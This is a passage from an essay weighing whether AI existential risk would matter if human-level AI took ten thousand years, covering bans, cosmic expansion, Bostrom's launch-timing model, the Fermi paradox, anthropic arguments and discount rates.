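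A ban could lapse and still work, however. If governments had dismantled the chip factories and nobody remembered how to train large models, developers might need decades to build a forbidden system, and the next government could restore the ban in time. People would accept a narrow ban more easily, but if it left systems just below the forbidden level in use everywhere, developers might need only a few months.

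Bostrom adds that giving up a technology has to be global as well as permanent, leaving no country or underground movement able to continue. A very stable political system with powerful surveillance might make it permanent, but he worries that such a system could change human life as radically as the technology it was meant to prevent. If it also locked humanity into a much worse future, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

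### Proposals to wait

Two recent proposals are much less ambitious, since both are meant to be temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation developers can use to train a model. The coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners use them, because the countries don't trust one another. The limits would last until people could develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk.

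*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the writers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. That ten-year delay is a thousandth as long as the one considered here. If human-level AI does take ten thousand years, it will much more likely be because it was hard to build, or because civilisation kept collapsing, than because everyone agreed to wait.

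## Ten thousand years on the cosmic scale

Ten thousand years is about twice as long as people have been writing, but stars burn for billions of years. If humanity could last for billions of years too, human-level AI that arrives in ten thousand years would put almost as much at risk as AI that arrives tomorrow.

### Karnofsky's timeline

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could set off an explosion of productivity this century. People or their digital descendants might then settle the galaxy, and whoever ran the process might fix its values for billions of years. He then imagines a reader who finds this far too hasty. Even if progress stagnates, civilisations keep rising and falling, and the technology takes 100,000 years, he says the difference "isn't even a pixel" on his timeline of the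 galaxy.

About 13.8 billion years have passed since the Big Bang, and Karnofsky allows another 1.4 billion for settling the galaxy. On a 2,000-pixel-wide chart of those 15.2 billion years, each pixel would stand for 7.6 million years. A delay of 100,000 years would take up about 1/76 of a pixel, and a delay of ten thousand years about 1/760.

Karnofsky accepts that a long delay would make the matter less urgent for people alive now. But he thinks we would still be among the tiny proportion of people who live before the galaxy fills up, and that even a small effect of our actions might be hugely amplified if it lasted until then. The chart can't show whether any effect would last.

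The chart also can't show that something too small to see on it is unimportant, since all of recorded history, including every war and every cure, is invisible at the same scale. It is a good reply to the claim that a late catastrophe would destroy less, but not to the claim that a late catastrophe is none of our business.

Humanity may also never settle the galaxy. Space travel might be too hard, people might not want to go, or they might destroy themselves first. Karnofsky puts the combined chance of such possibilities above 50 percent but doesn't consider them overwhelmingly likely. If we multiply the size of each possible future by its probability, the galaxy-wide future still makes up most of what humanity could lose.

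### What waiting costs in galaxies

Waiting reduces the number of galaxies we can ever reach, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this sphere the affectable universe, and it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. On a map showing galaxies at their present distances, its radius shrinks by about one light year every year.

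The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius *r*, so a small change in the radius changes the volume *V* by three times as large a fraction. In one year,

Δ*V*/*V* ≈ 3 × Δ*r*/*r* = 3/16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10.

By Ord's rounded figure, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Over ten thousand years, the loss would be about two parts in a million. That is about three galaxies a year, so the delay would put about 30,000 out of reach.

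Thirty thousand galaxies would be an enormous loss, but over 99.999 percent would remain. Ord argues that the proportion is what matters for most purposes, since a delay could easily bring a larger proportional gain. For example, the radius that a fleet can reach is proportional to its speed, so a ship travelling at half the speed of light could make up for leaving ten thousand years late by going only about 90 metres a second faster, roughly the speed of a high-speed train.

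Much longer delays would put more of the universe out of reach. According to Ord's figures, the affectable universe would shrink by 1 percent after 50 million years and by about 20 percent after a billion. After 150 billion years, it would contain only the 55 galaxies of our own group.

These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies people could reach, and a delay would matter less. If the expansion instead sped up so much that it tore even atoms apart within a finite time, a delay could matter more. Measurements fit a constant density, but they don't yet exclude the alternatives.

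Another civilisation might also take the galaxies first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so humanity's share would be far smaller than 20 billion galaxies.

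If other civilisations are expanding towards us, a delay would let them take territory we could have reached first. Suppose they are coming from every side at the speed we would expand, and that we would meet them after 200 million years if we left now. If we left *T* years late, each border would be closer to us by half the distance we could have travelled in *T* years. Ignoring the expansion of space, we would lose about one part in 13,000 of our territory by waiting ten thousand years. That is about forty times the loss from cosmic expansion alone, but still tiny.

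### Trading delay for safety

Bostrom has proposed a way to weigh delay against existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose, cautiously, that humanity could have a billion good years, all equally valuable. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about ten million years, which is 1 percent of that total. If the good future could last longer, the acceptable delay would be longer too.

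More exactly, let *p* be the chance that humanity reaches this future, *L* the future's length, *T* the delay, and Δ the amount by which the delay raises *p*. Waiting is worthwhile if

(*p* + Δ)(1 − *T*/*L*) > *p*.

For short delays, this means Δ has to exceed about *pT*/*L*. If *p* is close to 1, *L* is a billion years and *T* is ten thousand years, Δ only has to exceed a thousandth of a percentage point. So if the wait lowered the chance that AI destroys humanity from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, the gain would be about ten times the loss from waiting.

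Bostrom also calls the loss from each second of delay enormous, which may sound like an argument for hurrying. In one of his more cautious estimates, he assumes ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people living around each, or 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

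Ten thousand years of delay would then mean the loss of 10^25 lives. A billion years of such a civilisation would contain 10^30 lives, so the delay would lose one in every 100,000 of them, while extinction would lose them all. Larger population estimates increase both losses by the same factor, so they don't strengthen the case for speed over safety.

This calculation uses the impersonal view, which counts the lives of people who might never exist, and it does not discount later lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting to avoid a delay.

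The calculation also assumes that the long future would be good. Karnofsky is unsure whether spreading through the galaxy would be good, especially if it prevented other forms of life from ever emerging. If the future would be bad on balance, delaying it would be better. If it would be good but each extra galaxy adds less value than the last, the delay would lose even less value than the formula implies.

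### When to stop waiting

The exchange rate leaves out the main danger of a delay, which is that humanity might not survive it. Even at a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, ten thousand years would bring a 1.1 percent chance of extinction. That risk is about a thousand times as bad as losing ten thousand years from a billion-year future.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid strike, build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. By the paper's guess, a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each further year of safety research would lower that chance by one percentage point. The paper puts natural risks at 0.0001 percent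 a year. If natural risks were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added.

But at that pace safety research would be complete in 50 years. The remaining 9,950 years of a ten-thousand-year delay would make AI no safer and would add a natural risk of about 1 percent. The paper also puts the existential risks from nuclear war and from environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 a century each. If both stayed at that level for a hundred centuries, the combined risk would be about 18 percent.

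There is a general rule for when to stop waiting. Assume that a safe superintelligence would end all other dangers and that an unsafe one would end humanity. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity is still alive at time *t*, *h* the background hazard rate, and *p*(*t*) the chance that a superintelligence built at time *t* would be safe. The chance of a good outcome is then *S*(*t*) × *p*(*t*). Over a short time, *S* shrinks at the proportional rate *h*, while *p* grows at the proportional rate *p*′/*p*, where *p*′ is the yearly increase in *p*. Waiting helps as long as

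*p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) > *h*,

so people should stop when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. Since *p* can't rise above 1, it can't keep growing at any fixed percentage rate. So if the hazard never falls below some fixed level, it is eventually right to build the machine even if it is still dangerous.

Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and that research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year. With a background hazard of 1 in 1,300 a year, the best time to build is after about 200 years, when the risk is still 7 percent. With a hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year, the best time is after about 600 years, when the risk is about 0.1 percent. A delay of ten thousand years would be about right if the hazard were 1 in 870,000 a year and the risk from AI took over 1,200 years to halve.

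Nobody chooses the delay here, but the same quantities determine whether it would be welcome. If the background hazard were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have a 49 percent chance of surviving ten thousand years. The delay would then be slightly worse than building a superintelligence today with a 50 percent chance of disaster, even if the later one were perfectly safe. If the hazard were 1 in 87,000 a year, the delay would be an improvement as long as the later machine had more than a 56 percent chance of being safe.

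### The silence of the sky

If the universe is old enough for ten thousand years not to matter, other civilisations should have had plenty of time to build AI. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, and the puzzling absence of visible aliens later became known as the Fermi paradox. It suggests an argument against powerful AI:

1. Many civilisations in our galaxy developed technology long before we did.
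2. If powerful AI were possible, some of them would have built it.
3. The AI, or its owners, would have spread through the galaxy and left visible traces.
4. We see no such traces.
5. So powerful AI is probably impossible.

A long delay hardly weakens this argument. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, cites a calculation that the galaxy's Earth-like planets have a median age of 6.4 billion years. He infers that civilisations on them should on average be almost 2 billion years ahead of ours. Even if each had needed ten thousand years to go from our level of technology to human-level AI, most would have had it for a very long time.

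A single ambitious civilisation might make a visible difference. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, points out that starting to expand requires no more than building the first self-replicating spacecraft. In his models, whenever we should expect to see any expanding civilisation, the nearest typically covers about 1 percent of the sky.

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) argues that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe, and we see no sign of this. He expects falling birth rates to end intelligent species, and thinks their machines, being only tools, then stop working. But a spacecraft that copies itself needs neither consciousness nor a living owner, so the lack of signs shows at most that no such craft has reached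 us.

The first premise is the weakest. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply a chain of factors, such as the fraction of planets where life begins, using a single best guess for each. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how misleading this can be. Suppose nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at any given star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is about 4 in 10^44. Including the uncertainty in all nine factors raises that chance to 21 percent, because several of them may be very small at once.

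The real uncertainty is much greater, particularly about how easily life begins. Before taking the silence into account, Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Taking it into account raises the chance to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on which observations they include. The silence greatly lowers their estimate of how often life begins, but it lowers their median estimate of how long civilisations last by no more than about half. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible.

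The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that powerful AI is impossible. Assume, generously to the argument, that an impossible AI would guarantee silence, and that a possible one would always be visible if anyone else in the galaxy existed. With a 52 percent chance that we are alone, seeing nothing should raise the 10 percent only to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.52) ≈ 18 percent.

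So the silence should increase the doubt somewhat, but not nearly enough to dismiss the risk. The argument would be much stronger if astronomers discovered that life starts easily and often becomes intelligent.

Even if civilisations are common, they might not last long enough to build AI. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) suggests that societies with space telescopes may be fragile, since even the most advanced civilisations in history have rarely lasted more than a thousand years. If civilisations had a constant chance of ending each year and lasted a thousand years on average, only about 1 in 22,000 would last ten thousand years. A technology that took that long to develop would then be very rare, even though it was possible. But the fall of Rome didn't end the development of technology on Earth, so the lifespans of empires are a poor guide to how long a species has to build AI.

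Expanding civilisations could also exist without us having seen them. Ord explains that if one expands towards us at half the speed of light, its territory is already halfway here when its first light arrives. Hanson and colleagues add a selection effect, since people like us can't evolve in places that such civilisations have already taken. Civilisations that expand faster than about three quarters of the speed of light are also visible only briefly before they arrive, so we should expect an empty sky even if they hold nearly half the universe.

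Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the silence, that AI is possible and destroys the civilisations that build it. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that superintelligence may arrive before civilisations settle other planets. But an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space, as Karnofsky points out, so this doesn't explain why we see no machines.

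*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses the possibility that advanced AI would see no reason to expand, because the desire to conquer space comes from human vanity. The paper replies that what is rational depends on a system's goals, and that civilisations with AI and automated industry should at least send out quiet probes, which we might easily have missed. The silence is therefore poor evidence either that AI is harmless or that it is deadly.

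### Pereira's anthropic argument

Another argument starts from the fact that we are human. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of some relevant group of observers. Pereira supports it with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone did so, five thousand people would win and three would lose.

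Pereira changes the principle to deal with animals. If every conscious creature counted equally, a random observer would almost certainly not be human. He therefore weights each moment of experience by how much consciousness it contains, and supposes that a human mind contains far more than a mouse's. He then considers machines that surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse:

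1. If people create one such machine, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will have most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. We should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so such machines probably don't have most of it.
4. So people will probably never create one.

Pereira says this also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, since progress might stop before reaching it. Similarly, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over 10 miles long.

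The argument applies to the whole of time, so it makes little difference when the machines arrive. Ten billion people living century-long lives for ten thousand years would add 10^12 human lives to the total. Bostrom's figures imply 10^30 future lives, which is 10^18 times as many, and machines with much larger minds could outweigh those 10^12 lives by even more.

Suppose two futures seem equally likely at first. In one, all experience is human, while in the other only one part in a million is. If you reason as if you were a random sample of all experience, finding that you are human makes the second future about a million times less likely than the first. But the same reasoning would count just as heavily against a future in which humanity flourishes for billions of years, because we would then be implausibly early in human history. This is the doomsday argument, and many people take it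 as a sign that the reasoning is mistaken.

The result doesn't hold under a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, on which you should reason as if you were a random member of all *possible* observers. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why aliens might be dormant, contrasts this principle with Pereira's starting point. The assumption favours worlds with more observers. If it is combined with Pereira's weighting, the odds of the second future relative to the first rise by a factor of a million, because the second contains a million times as much experience. Finding that you are human then lowers those odds by the same factor, so the two futures are equally likely again. Philosophers haven't agreed on which principle is right, and Pereira's conclusion depends on the choice.

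His weighting rule is also suspicious because he introduces it to avoid making human experience untypical, then uses the claim that human experience is typical as evidence about the future. He admits that nobody has established whether humans have enough consciousness to outweigh the far more numerous animals.

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if machine minds commonly outlast their creators, a random observer may be more likely to be artificial than biological. This is true only if the machines are conscious. Pereira rejects Searle's Chinese room argument, but he also proposes Φ, the quantity from integrated information theory, as a possible measure of consciousness, and digital computers would have almost no consciousness by that measure. Superintelligent computers could then fill the galaxy and still have almost none of its conscious experience, so we could not infer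 from being human whether they will exist.

Pereira says that the argument only lowers the probability of superintelligence and doesn't identify any obstacle to it. Superintelligence might be unlikely because such machines are very hard to build, or because we destroy ourselves first. Because the argument concerns all the experience in the universe, it is consistent with a few unlucky species building superintelligence, as long as most do not.

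## Why the delay matters to people alive now and to those who discount the future

From an impersonal view, if humanity can expect a billion good years, waiting ten thousand of them for superintelligence sacrifices almost nothing. But nobody alive today is likely to be here in ten thousand years, so for us a machine that arrives too late to kill or cure us might as well never arrive.

On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, a ten-thousand-year delay removes the danger. But people who hold this view should also be very disappointed by the delay if superintelligence would have been as useful as some hope.

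### Forty years or 1,400

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom works out how much existing people stand to gain. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with the right goals might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

He gives the average person 40 more years without it, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. If launching today has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

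(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* has to be below about 97 percent.

Life might also get better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then worthwhile if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The limit rises to 98.6 percent if life becomes twice as good, and to 99.7 percent if it becomes ten times as good. But these high limits depend on very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and did not improve its quality, the limit would be 33 percent.

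They also depend on nearly everyone getting the treatments. A reader of Bostrom's paper suggests that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get them. The treatments would then add a little over four hours to the average person's remaining life, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 1 in 80,000.

### How long existing people should wait

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose the risk is *p*₀ today and safety work removes a fraction *g* of what remains each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the expected remaining years of life if the launch happens at time *t* are

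*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative.

Bostrom then adds a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, so that people care less about a year of life the later it comes. This makes the distant centuries after a successful launch much less valuable, but hardly changes the value of the next few decades, so people become less willing to gamble.

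| Risk if launched today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years |
| 99% | 0.1% | 58 years | 825 years |

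(The paper gives 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader noticed the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Most of the recommended waits are short, because fast safety research is soon done and very slow research leaves people dying while they wait. The long waits come from combining a very high risk with slow progress. Even then, a long wait is an odd recommendation for people alive now, since at the model's death rate only about nine of the world's eight billion people would still be alive after 825 years.

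A person's chance of surviving ten thousand years until the launch is e^(−250), or about 10^(−109). The second term of the formula is then effectively zero, and *E* is 40 years whether the machine is perfectly safe or certain to kill everyone. Launching today with a 10 percent risk would instead give people an expected 1,260 years. The delay therefore shortens a billion-year future by only one part in 100,000, but it reduces the life existing people could have expected by about 97 percent.

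Bostrom thinks that if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. But even if everyone's life expectancy rose to 1,400 years tomorrow, only about 1 person in 1,300 would live through a ten-thousand-year delay. Some readers suggest preserving people's brains in the hope that later technology can revive them. That would give the dead an interest in the distant launch too, but someone would have to look after the brains for the whole ten thousand years.

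### Refinements to the model

If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the 29-year wait in the table falls to zero. If people also value an extra year less when they already have many, the wait is 4.4 years. Bostrom thinks many people do value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system during the pause, they should release it sooner if it passes and later if it fails.

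The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and cannot wait as long, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would set an even earlier date.

Bostrom writes that none of this supports a particular policy on its own, and he leaves the impersonal view for future work. The choice of view greatly changes how long a delay is justified. By the exchange rate he proposed in 2003, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth waiting ten million years. In the 2026 model, when the risk is already low, the same reduction is worth 14 years of life to each person, but each year of waiting takes away about 34, so it is worth waiting about five months.

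### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which analysis they publish first and which they put off.

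Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being but leaves out most of what they want. He cares about future generations himself, and he expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Finally, the paper doesn't discuss consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

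Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated truth, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several views share power, so its implications are worth working out even though he doesn't claim it is correct. He adds that people can study a decision's effects without settling who should make it. Some people may want a later launch because they love their grandchildren, he says, but others may want an earlier one because they love their parents.

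The point about who decides is fair. But the reply about parents and grandchildren covers only relatives who are already alive, so it doesn't answer someone who cares whether humanity continues. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary, lists this concern among the main things the paper underrates.

It is hard to say how much people care about future generations. One reader cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked a simple, unqualified question. Bostrom points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Another reader, Oliver Habryka, replies that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. He thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily.

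Even moderate concern for the future changes the results a good deal. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk is 20 percent today and safety progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent, while life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case.

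The rerun doesn't show how much people ought to give up. If they added up years of life, they would have to give up nearly everything. Eight billion people living for 1,400 years get about 10^13 years between them, while Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^30 future lives, each a century long, comes to 10^32. Someone who counted a possible person's year as a billionth of a billionth of an existing person's would still put the future first. A moral parliament avoids this by giving each view a fixed share of the votes, however many people matter under that view. But the answer then depends on the shares, and nobody has a good way to set them.

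Another reader notes that the simple model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it is the better one for anyone who cares about the future, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replies that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. He adds that there may be reasons to regard killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance.

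Some people want policy to focus on the present. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the idea that extinction has extraordinary moral weight to Bostrom's own 2003 essay, and rejects the argument for slowing AI that others have based on it.

### People who will be alive when the machine arrives

On a less extreme person-affecting view, it is no loss if people are never born, but the interests of everyone who ever will be born still count. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of a person who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The fact that the child wasn't born yet doesn't excuse the person who left the glass.

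On this view, a machine that kills ten billion people in ten thousand years does something terrible to each of them, so the delay doesn't make the danger negligible. The catastrophe is no worse, though, for preventing the births of a trillion more people. Someone with a person-affecting outlook can dismiss the distant risk only by counting just the people who exist now. That narrower view ignores the victims because they haven't been born yet, and I find it much harder to accept.

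### What a discount rate does in ten thousand years

Another way to dismiss the risk is to give everyone's interests some weight, but less the later they come. If the yearly rate of pure time preference is ρ, a benefit or harm *T* years away counts for

1/(1 + ρ)^*T*

of what it would count for today. At 1 percent a year, something ten thousand years away keeps about 6 × 10^(−44) of its value, or very roughly 10^(−43). The loss of 10^30 lives at that date would matter less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of one person dying today. Anyone who accepts this rate can forget about the risk.

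At 0.1 percent a year, the same event keeps about 1 part in 22,000 of its value, so ten billion deaths would still count as much as about 450,000 deaths today. But even at this low rate the galaxies count for almost nothing, because something a million years away keeps only about 10^(−434) of its value. An event ten thousand years away keeps at least half its value only if the rate is below about 0.007 percent a year.

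### The case against pure time preference

The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit attacked this kind of discounting in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They accept that there are often good reasons to give later effects less weight, but argue that the mere passage of time isn't one of them:

- Predictions about the distant future are less reliable. That is a reason to multiply an effect by its probability, and some distant effects are quite predictable.
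- Later people may be richer, so an extra dollar may do them less good. This doesn't apply if they turn out to be poorer, and it doesn't make their deaths less bad.
- Money can earn interest, so it may be better to invest now and help people later. That is a reason to invest, and it does nothing for the victims if nobody does.

The argument from interest also doesn't hold over ten thousand years, because a dollar earning 1 percent a year for that long would become about 10^43 dollars, which no economy could pay.

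Cowen and Parfit ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If Cleopatra, who lived about 2,050 years ago, had discounted future deaths at 1 percent a year, the death of everyone alive today would have mattered to her about as much as the deaths of eleven of her contemporaries. This seems to me a decisive objection to using such a rate over thousands of years.

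### The best defence of it

The best defence appeals to partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps each generation may likewise care more about itself and its near descendants. The economist Kenneth Arrow added that complete impartiality would require too much of people. Suppose a sacrifice today would bring a tiny benefit to each of infinitely many later generations. If all generations count equally, the total benefit is unlimited, so people today should make the sacrifice even if it leaves them with almost nothing.

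Parfit replies that we can set a moral limit on the sacrifices required of any generation without treating later people as less important. That seems the better solution, since a limit on sacrifice doesn't also permit people to harm their descendants carelessly. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore foreigners whom its weapons tests would kill.

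Partiality also differs from a constant discount rate. People may care far less about a stranger than about their own child, but someone born in the year 12,000 isn't much more of a stranger to us than someone born in the year 3000. Yet a discount rate of 1 percent a year would give the later person nearly 10^39 times less weight. Partiality might therefore justify giving distant people a thousandth of the weight we give ourselves, but not a weight as small as 10^(−43).

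Someone who is unsure about discounting should also hesitate to use the 1 percent rate. Suppose a person is 99 percent confident in that rate and gives a 1 percent chance to the view that time doesn't matter at all. If it makes sense to average the two views, the distant event keeps about 1 percent of its value, nearly all of it from the second view. Philosophers disagree about whether people can average moral views this way.

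### Discounting because humanity might not survive

Discounting for the chance of extinction uses almost the same mathematics but involves no preference about time. It makes sense to multiply a distant benefit by the chance that anyone will still be around to enjoy it. Cowen and Parfit would not object, because this is ordinary reasoning about probability.

Discounting the future because it matters less is easy to confuse with discounting it because humanity may not survive, since both can use the same rate. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, discounted future well-being by 0.1 percent a year, but only to allow for possible extinction. That rate implies a nearly 10 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century, and only a 1 in 22,000 chance that it lasts ten thousand years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance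 of lasting that long is almost 99 percent, so the risk justifies almost no discount.

If both hazards seem equally likely, humanity has about a 49 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hazard is low. Averaging the two hazards and discounting at about 0.05 percent a year would wrongly put that chance below 1 percent. Anyone who has already allowed for extinction in estimating the chance that AI ever arrives shouldn't discount for it again.

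## Whether anything done today could affect a risk ten thousand years away

A risk is urgent only if acting now would do more good than leaving the work for later. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and may make Earth too hot for complex life in roughly 500 million years, but nobody needs to work on that danger this year. Similarly, someone can care as much about a person born in the year 12,000 as about a neighbour and still have no reason to do anything for that person today.

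### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. He allowed that people might one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars, and that AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't think the risk was urgent. He said it was so far off that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He gave general intelligence a similar timescale in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*.

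As evidence that human-level AI was far away, he pointed out that translation programs had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. Machines now translate well, so this evidence is much weaker. But if AI were thousands of years away, his point about productive work would still need an answer.

Russell answered that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, people would start working on the problem at once. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI. He compares this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

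These replies get weaker as the wait gets longer. If a danger arrives in *T* years and preparing for it takes *L* years, people have to start within *T* − *L* years. Preparing for an asteroid fifty years away could easily take most of that time. With ten thousand years to go, preparations could take a thousand years and people could still put them off for nine thousand. Likewise, passengers on a ship leaving for Mars in ten thousand years could work out the air supply nearer the time. People who prepared for AI later would also have better tools and a clearer idea of the machine.

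The asteroid is also a misleading comparison because the effect of a push on an asteroid grows with time, while the effect of an early action in human affairs usually fades. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 3,000 kilometres off course in ten years and, ignoring the pull of the planets, about 3 million kilometres in ten thousand, so the earlier people act, the smaller the push they need.

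Stephen Hawking made a similar comparison, which Bryan Walsh quotes in Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*. If aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, we wouldn't just wait for them. But if they were coming in ten thousand years, the most useful thing we could do might be to preserve the message.

### How influence fades

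Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this fading for attempts to put the world into a better state, hoping it will stay there. Later events can cancel the benefit if they undo the improvement, as when a government repeals a good law, or if they would have brought it about anyway, as when a later government would have passed the same law. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the action still makes a difference after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), the same formula as for a species' chance of surviving a constant yearly risk.

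| Yearly chance that something cancels the effect | Chance that it lasts 50 years | Chance that it lasts ten thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 4 × 10^(−42)% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% | 90% |

Over fifty years, most of the effect remains even at the highest of these rates. Over ten thousand years, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that the effect lasts is about 1 in 22,000. The result depends almost entirely on the rate, which nobody knows how to measure.

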